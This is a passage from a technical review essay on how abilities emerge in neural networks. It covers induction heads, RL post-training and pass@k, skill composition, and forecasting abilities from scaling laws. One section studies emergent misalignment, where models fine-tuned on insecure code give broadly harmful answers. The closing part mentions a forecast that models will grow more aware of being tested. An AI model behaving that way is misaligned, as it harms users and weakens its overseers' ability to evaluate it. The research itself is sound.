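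Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what replaced in-context learning in a two-layer network. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the network had memorised the label for the last character but could use it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a prompt, the network followed the swapped labels early in training and the memorised ones later.

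The two strategies shared most of their circuit. The second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output, hardly changed during the switch. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position.

This sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appeared. When the researchers randomised the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, training stalled on a long plateau. When they supplied the second layer from a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy, in-context learning formed quickly. In-context learning was easier to learn when the task could also be solved another way.

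Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model, in which two mechanisms share some parts and compete over others. Based on the model, they expected in-context learning to last if it was both faster to learn and just as accurate in the end. They therefore changed the data so that the matching character in the prompt was the identical drawing, not another example of the same type. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

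### What each account gets right

The data-based account identifies conditions that researchers can change to produce or suppress in-context learning. In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), when researchers reset the weights of induction heads during training, the network formed even more of them, as long as the data stayed the same. But researchers can't predict from a list of helpful data properties how long the ability will take to form or whether it will last.

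Wurgaft and colleagues' Bayesian account does not need the network's weights to predict when one strategy gives way to another. However, it compares only strategies the network can already carry out and omits how hard they are to learn. The plateau that Singh and colleagues found shows why this matters. Randomising the labels removed the competing strategy, which should have favoured in-context learning on both fit and complexity, yet the network struggled to learn it.

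The dynamical account attributes the plateau to parts that must form together, and it led to a correct prediction about which data would prevent fading. However, the researchers chose the constants in their small model by hand, so the model reproduces the order of events in a real transformer but not their timing.

The accounts of how models learn from examples in the prompt may describe different mechanisms. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found clear induction heads in a model trained on a copying task but none in one trained on linear regression. An account that works for regression therefore may not explain how language models copy and extend patterns.

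### In pretrained language models

Induction heads form early in pretrained models of every size, provided the models have at least two layers. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it is still unclear when and why they form on natural text. They also don't form as part of one general reorganisation of attention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared them with another common pattern, in which heads attend to the token that marks the start of a text. In two models with about 1 billion parameters, one of these patterns took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to form as the other. Only one of them formed gradually, while the other appeared suddenly.

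Researchers have now run removal experiments on larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task when all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing only the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in some small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did at least as much damage.

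*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 language models and found that learning a task from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, such as translating into French. These heads mattered more than induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many of them started out as induction heads, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads. The sudden early gain that Olsson and colleagues measured is therefore probably only a step towards this ability.

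Models can take far longer to learn the later steps of using examples in a prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested copies of two OLMo-2 models, saved during training, on prompts with labelled examples. Both models could already repeat a recurring label in the earliest copies tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. The model with 1 billion parameters took until somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens to learn to stop supplying a label when none had recurred. Both models learned last to choose a label according to the type of item.

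Copying can also lose influence in a real language model. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the direct contribution of a set of copying heads in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and was below 0.10 by 336 billion. But the heads were still active, since switching them off had as large an effect at about 1 trillion tokens as at 168 billion. This looks more like a change in how the model combines its methods than the disappearance seen in small networks. In Olsson and colleagues' models, too, the overall benefit of a longer context stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training.

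The task-diversity threshold is harder to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because each was a separate list of weights, but they note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Without such a count, nobody can calculate how far a language model is from the threshold or when Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would predict a switch.

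## Do the theories cover abilities gained after pretraining?

Most of the theories so far describe one long run of next-token prediction. Developers then train the model further in stages collectively called post-training. Many abilities of current models come from these stages, as Mowshowitz's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggested.

One method of training a model after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as questions with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the algorithm makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less so.

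Most of the theories assume that the training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so what it can learn depends on what it can already do. If it solves a problem with probability p, a batch of G answers contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, this is 57% if p is 10%, 8% if p is 1%, and 0.08% if p is 0.01%. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from eight wrong answers.

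### Counting attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, its chance is 90% on half the problems and zero on the others.

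| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original solves almost twice as many problems in 64 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings of this kind in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model (one that has had only pretraining) scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

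Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest word problems in GSM8K. Of the 25 problems each model had answered correctly, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. Their stronger claim, that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, has less support. They found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but they tested only two problems.

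By contrast, training a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, known as distillation, raised the whole pass@k curve. The smaller model therefore seems to have learned new ways of reasoning.

Newer results mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one attempt (pass@1) and all 29 within 64 attempts (pass@64). In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, though the drop amounts to only one problem in thirty.

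Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions behind the improvement, using a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
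| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the main experiment, the hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed few decisions, but those changes were hard to imitate. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points, as if to check its work, cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. A sampling method that favours the base model's most likely solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems.

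Pass@k can't strictly separate a new ability from a rare one. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. But a solution with a probability of 0.1% has only a 23% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training raises that probability to 90%, the gain is very useful, whether or not the ability counts as new.

### Learning to compose

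In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. They object that the evidence against this comes from tasks the base model already does well when given many attempts. They therefore invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats it, g(f("cat")) is "tactac".

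The model first learned the individual functions through next-token prediction. After reinforcement learning on compositions, it could handle combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues explain in a post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to compose them.

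Experiments on mathematics show a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on problems made by joining two existing ones. On three-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a model with 30 billion parameters scored 78%, compared with 58%.

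*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models could already do each step of a chained calculation, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved them only if they had first been given worked examples with two parts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The outcome depends on both whether the model can perform each step and whether it sometimes produces a complete solution. Qu found that models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the steps made large gains possible. In a run with 100,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand gets about 100 correct solutions to learn from, while one that succeeds once in ten million will probably get none.

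This also helps explain why studies of released models found so little that was new, since their base models could already solve many of the test problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, in which they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The training first strengthened individual steps and then merged several into valid shortcuts. Whether this happened depended on how pretraining had organised the steps.

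The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in several families of language models. But it gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new solutions may come from the teacher, as in distillation. The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning alone can build new procedures still comes from artificial tasks.

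Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover these results, because it derives competence on combined skills from a falling pretraining loss. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore studied composition directly in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, such as a − (b × (c + d)). So the structure of a combination affects when a model learns it, and a count of skills doesn't capture that structure.

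### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the training topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and secure code did not produce it. It also largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course.

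Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. None of the theories had led people to expect it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues later argued that training finds a general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, more easily than a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the training topic. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that this argument is based on measures of efficiency and stability. In the terms of the earlier theories, an efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits the data when the weights shift slightly.

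In a linear model, a general solution can need smaller weights than a narrow one. Suppose a model is learning to give bad medical advice, and its score for bad advice should rise from 0 to 1. It has a feature for bad advice in general, which responds to medical questions with strength 3, and a feature for bad medical advice only, which responds with strength 1. The narrow solution needs a weight of 1 on the second feature, while the general solution needs a weight of only 1/3 on the first, so its squared weight is a ninth as large.

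Gradient descent starting from zero would put weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on the two features. The score would then be 0.9 on a question about something else, where only the general feature is active. Adding good answers to other questions to the training data would push the model towards the narrow solution.

This is a soft inductive bias, and it resembles Varma and colleagues' efficiency account of grokking. But a rule such as "misbehave everywhere" is efficient only if pretraining has already provided a strong general feature for misbehaviour. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a rule's simplicity depends on what the model has already learned.

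Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by using different learning-rate schedules while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. None of the runs produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and misbehaved much less. This is consistent with the efficiency argument, but they tried only a limited range of schedules, and the runs may all have ended near the same solution.

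### Rival explanations

Fine-tuning may instead activate a character, or persona, that the model learned from human text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model caused misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%. These interventions are good evidence that the directions matter, and they suggest what the easily learned general feature might be.

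Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the earlier training that made the model safe. If so, the fine-tuned model should behave like the pretrained model, which lacks that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found only a weak correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' harmlessness scores on general questions, and their average scores usually differed. Erosion may contribute, but reverting to the pretrained model's behaviour doesn't explain most of the variation in scores.

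Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. The same fine-tuning content caused about half as much misbehaviour when written as code instead of advice.

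They also compared the internal directions associated with misbehaviour. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

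The distance measure has limits. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Both choices can make the relation look stronger. Distance also failed to predict what happened when they rephrased a question. They argued against the persona account by showing that distance and harmfulness had almost no correlation, on average, in models instructed to act evil. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so instructed personas don't all behave alike.

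The accounts may be partly compatible. A general feature that is easy to learn could be a persona, and it could still have a stronger effect on prompts that resemble the training data. A core shared across domains is harder to reconcile with directions that differ between advice and code. The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates of misbehaviour shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and treats the cause of the broad generalisation as unresolved.

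### Extending the theories

Singular learning theory now has a version for reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the amount by which a model's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that a similar trade-off between regret and the local learning coefficient governs an idealised Bayesian learner. They tested the theory on a network that learned to find cheese on a grid. The network first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, where the cheese often was, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, but nobody has yet shown this in a language model.

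The quantization model and the account based on competition for capacity would need larger changes. Both rank skills by how often the training data require them, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to use a skill successfully some of the time before it can learn from it.

The theory of lazy training has come closest to practical use. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalise the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. They prove that with a strong enough penalty, fine-tuning stays close to regression with fixed features, which come from the pretrained model instead of random weights. Before fine-tuning starts, properties of the kernel defined by these features help predict how well it will work. Without the penalty, fine-tuning is not always lazy, and too strong a penalty can harm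 performance.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most weights change along nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning. A straight line typically accounted for about 80% of the variation in a weight over time, compared with about 40% in supervised fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of tokens also changed almost linearly. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the linearity to noisy rewards, which allow only frequent, consistent patterns to accumulate. As this explanation predicts, adding noise to supervised fine-tuning made the paths straighter.

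Their mathematical analysis, which assumes lazy training, implies that the update stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the starting model's successful answers, multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This factor is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1%. If training were exactly lazy, it could only adjust how much the pretrained model's existing features count. That would support the view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing abilities, although it could still combine those features in new ways.

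But linear change over time doesn't prove that training is lazy. Even a weight that jumped once, exactly halfway through training, would fit a straight line with an R² of 0.75, above the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for strong linearity. Their successful extrapolation is better evidence. They alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones and, after 180 real steps, matched the AIME accuracy that ordinary training reached in 1,100. Extrapolating too far made the model worse.

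Nearly linear training can also produce what looks like a sudden ability. If the log-probability of a correct solution rises steadily from −8 by 1 nat every 100 steps, the chance of success is 1.8% after 400 steps and 37% after 700.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues saw models learn the directions for misbehaviour within a narrow window of training steps during supervised fine-tuning. A lazy model learns each direction fastest at the beginning and then slows down, so a late burst of learning would suggest that the features had changed.

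## Has any theory predicted an ability before it appeared?

Emergent misalignment surprised experts, and the explanations came afterwards. An explanation can be correct even if it didn't help anyone predict the result, so when a forecast succeeds, it matters what it was based on.

A researcher who has tested small models on three-digit addition can extend the curve of their scores to a larger model without knowing why the curve has its shape. A researcher who has watched a large model add can suggest that a general circuit overtook a memorising one. Only a prediction derived from a theory could show that theory to be wrong. This is harder, because the researcher has to measure the theory's inputs, such as how often sums occur in the training text, and then, before anyone has trained a model large enough to add, calculate the size at which addition will appear.

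Most published forecasts extend curves.

### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on almost any ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such small probabilities in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling answers to each question until one or two were right, up to about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the chance of success by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts.

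Like Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, they took the chance of success for a model with N parameters to be roughly

exp(−cN^(−α))

so log(−log(chance of success)) plotted against log N is a straight line, which one can extend to larger models.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. In each series, they used the smaller models' scores to forecast the scores of the largest model.

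| Test | Actual score | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve for each question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming (HumanEval), code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming (HumanEval), mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each question separately gave a forecast within 0.05% of the true programming score in the code series. But the forecast was 19% too high on Emoji Movie, a task of guessing films from emoji that researchers often cite as an emergent ability. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and still failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so the results don't show that the curve holds where scores rise steeply. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because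 lucky guesses hide the small improvements it needs to measure.

On five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, performance departed from the straight line, improving faster and faster as models grew. Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration, because the hardest step increasingly limits progress. They suggest instead that a model has several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines its score, an idea they took from Varma and colleagues' work on grokking.

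A made-up example shows why this would make forecasting difficult. Let x be a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. One circuit succeeds with probability exp(−8x^(−0.1)) and another with probability exp(−20x^(−0.5)). The first succeeds more often up to a size of about 10. Extending its curve to a size of 100 predicts a success rate of 0.6%, but at that size the second circuit succeeds 14% of the time.

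This is the only place where Hu and colleagues use a theory of generalisation. They fitted a two-circuit formula to scores they already had, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

### Forecasting one test from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three weighted combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within a family, this first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, though some families got more from the same computation than others.

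To forecast another ability, they fitted an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the three combinations. They normally fitted it using the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then checked it on the 30 stronger ones. The curve accurately forecast performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Forecasts from training computation alone were much worse. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to cut the computation limit to a quarter of its usual value, because too many of the weaker models already scored almost perfectly.

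The same approach worked for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, and programming ability had a large weight in both predictions.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By September they had tested the curves on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the forecasts remained accurate.

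This is a stricter test than most, but each forecast requires the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so the method predicts one ability from others once the model exists. To forecast an untrained model's abilities, researchers would first have to extend the trend line for its model family to the planned amount of computation. The method also does not use a theory of why abilities rise together.

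### Bringing the jump forward

Both methods need some models that succeed occasionally. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked what can be forecast when every available model performs close to chance. They found that models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in their development. Using more fine-tuning examples moved this point to a still higher loss.

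They described the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k(log n)^a + c

They fit k, a and c to fine-tuned models, then set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting equation predicts the loss at which models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

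They fitted the formula to saved copies of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four tests, and some were much closer. By leaving out the later copies, they measured how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first models to beat chance had used 4.3 times as much computation as the models behind the earliest successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on common-sense questions.

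An error of 0.1 nats is not small. For the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the loss by that much takes about six times the computation, more than any of these leads. One forecast on GSM8K also failed, although another based on weaker models succeeded.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast for an ability that the available models lacked. The three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The formula put the threshold for this ability at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The forecast applies only to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2, so larger models trained on different text don't test it.

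The method assumes that pretraining loss determines ability, which Du and colleagues had proposed based on observation. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there. Huang and colleagues' account of competition for capacity may explain the shift, since fine-tuning makes a rare task common and a smaller network should then keep it. But Snell and colleagues found the formula for E(n) by fitting curves rather than deriving it from that account.

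OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contains forecasts that extrapolate much further, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. The smaller models already had the forecast abilities to some degree. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

### How often the curves fail

Researchers choose which tasks to forecast, so successful forecasts are a selected sample. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* gives a better idea of the overall record. It examined laws that predict test scores from pretraining loss and found that a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. A forecaster doesn't know beforehand whether a new task belongs to that 39%. The figure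 doesn't measure the reliability of the three methods above, which use different curves, but Snell and colleagues' method also assumes a stable relation between loss and score.

Schaeffer and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options, because forecasters must predict the probabilities of those options as well as that of the correct answer. Networks of the same size can also succeed or fail depending on the random seed, so Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast must include the probability of success as well as the score of a successful run. Snell and colleagues checked their thresholds on single training runs, so they could not measure how results vary between seeds.

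Predicted learning curves can also be reconstructions of past learning rather than forecasts. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from those of similar tasks, but only for models that had already learned the composite tasks.

### Predictions derived from theory

Theories have produced some predictions about small networks. Varma and colleagues used their efficiency account to predict ungrokking before anyone had observed it, and Singh and colleagues used their model of two interacting strategies to find data that stopped in-context learning from fading. In both cases, the researchers had chosen the task and predicted how a known ability would respond to a change in training, not that an unknown ability would appear.

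*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to deriving an improvement from theory for language models of practical size. It compares Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer, with a hybrid that replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

An attention layer can look up any earlier token. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track an arbitrarily long series of changes, such as the cup swaps in a shell game. A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and updates a memory of fixed size. With the right kind of update it can track the swaps, but it can't look up an entry in an arbitrarily long list, because the list outgrows its memory.

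Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve a problem that needs both abilities. In this problem, a program swaps the values of several variables many times, then uses one of them to pick an entry from a list. When they trained small networks on it, the hybrid stayed almost perfect at every length tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse as the programs grew longer. According to the theory, the recurrent update must also be able to swap two stored values. In a hybrid without this feature, accuracy fell to 57% on the longest programs, where guessing gives about 50%.

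Here a theory does connect a named ability to a particular design, and the experiment could have contradicted it. But the theory describes what a network can compute with suitable weights. It doesn't predict whether training on ordinary text will find those weights, or when.

### From expressive power to a scaling law

Merrill and colleagues extend the quantization model to explain why an advantage on shell games might lower the loss on ordinary text. They suppose that an architecture can't properly express a share ε of the quanta. It may still learn to approximate such a quantum, for example with a large table of common cases, but this can require more examples or more parameters, or leave a higher loss.

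Consider only the number of examples. In the original model, a network needs τ examples to learn a quantum, and its excess loss is proportional to (τ/D)^(α/(α+1)) after D training tokens. If the inexpressible quanta need a larger number of examples, τ′, averaging over both kinds gives an excess loss proportional to

[(1 − ε)τ^(α/(α+1)) + ε(τ′)^(α/(α+1))] · D^(−α/(α+1))

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε, which lowers the part in square brackets. The exponent of D stays the same, because it depends only on how common the various quanta are in the text. If α is 0.35, ε is 10% and inexpressible quanta need ten times as many examples, the part in brackets is 8% larger than if ε were zero, and the model needs about 35% more text to reach the same loss.

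To measure the difference, Merrill and colleagues trained both architectures at seven sizes up to about 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each, and fitted the usual scaling law. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This difference alone means the transformer needs almost 1.8 times as much text to make the data term equally small. The coefficients for model size were too close to tell apart, as were the exponents when the researchers let them vary.

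The full-scale hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The fitted law also gave the hybrid's final loss to within 0.3%, though extending the law this way doesn't depend on the theory of quanta.

The prediction came first only in a loose sense. Merrill and colleagues favoured the hybrid because they believe an architecture should be as expressive as possible while remaining practical to train. Other developers had already reported encouraging results with hybrids. Merrill's team uses the argument from quanta to explain a gain it had already measured.

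The argument also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because nobody has measured ε or τ′. If the hybrid can express everything, the measured coefficients are consistent with a transformer that needs ten times as many examples for 20% of quanta, or a hundred times as many for 8%.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the theory well. A hybrid whose recurrent layers can't swap stored values should be less expressive, but it scaled about as well as the full version. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this possible conflict and note that more stable training may contribute to the gain. Hybrids built with Mamba, a less expressive recurrent layer, scaled less well, which supports the theory.

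The problems used to show the hybrid's extra power were small programs, but after pretraining it scored lower than Olmo 3 on programming (17.1 against 19.6) and higher on multiple-choice science questions (67.4 against 64.0). A further stage of training put it slightly ahead on programming as well. These results don't refute the theory, because writing a program isn't the same as tracing one, but they do show how little the theory can predict about particular abilities.

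### When the method of training changes

A fitted curve describes models built and trained in one particular way. By Merrill and colleagues' estimate, their law for transformers would overstate how much training text a hybrid model of the same size needs, by a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues also warn that models with a different architecture or training method may not have the same abilities at the same loss.

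OpenAI's pretraining loss shows that a trend can change abruptly. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and Pachocki describes the acceleration in 2026 as steep. A curve fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted this. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Scaling laws account for extra computation, through model size and the amount of training text, but they assume a fixed training method, so they can't predict the effect of research.

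The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. The company changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Even an accurate forecast of loss would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest loss possible on OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 closes 44% of the gap to that minimum if the minimum is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the minimum to bring larger leaps in ability.

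The link between loss and particular abilities is even weaker, as nobody foresaw the abilities that appeared at earlier points on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 does include one specific change, that models will become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. But he bases this on recent progress rather than a theory of learning, and models already have this awareness to some extent.

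Pachocki also thinks that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. AI has already helped design OpenAI's most recent models. If he is right, how fast loss falls will depend partly on how good models become at research, and a forecaster would have to predict that ability before extending the curve.
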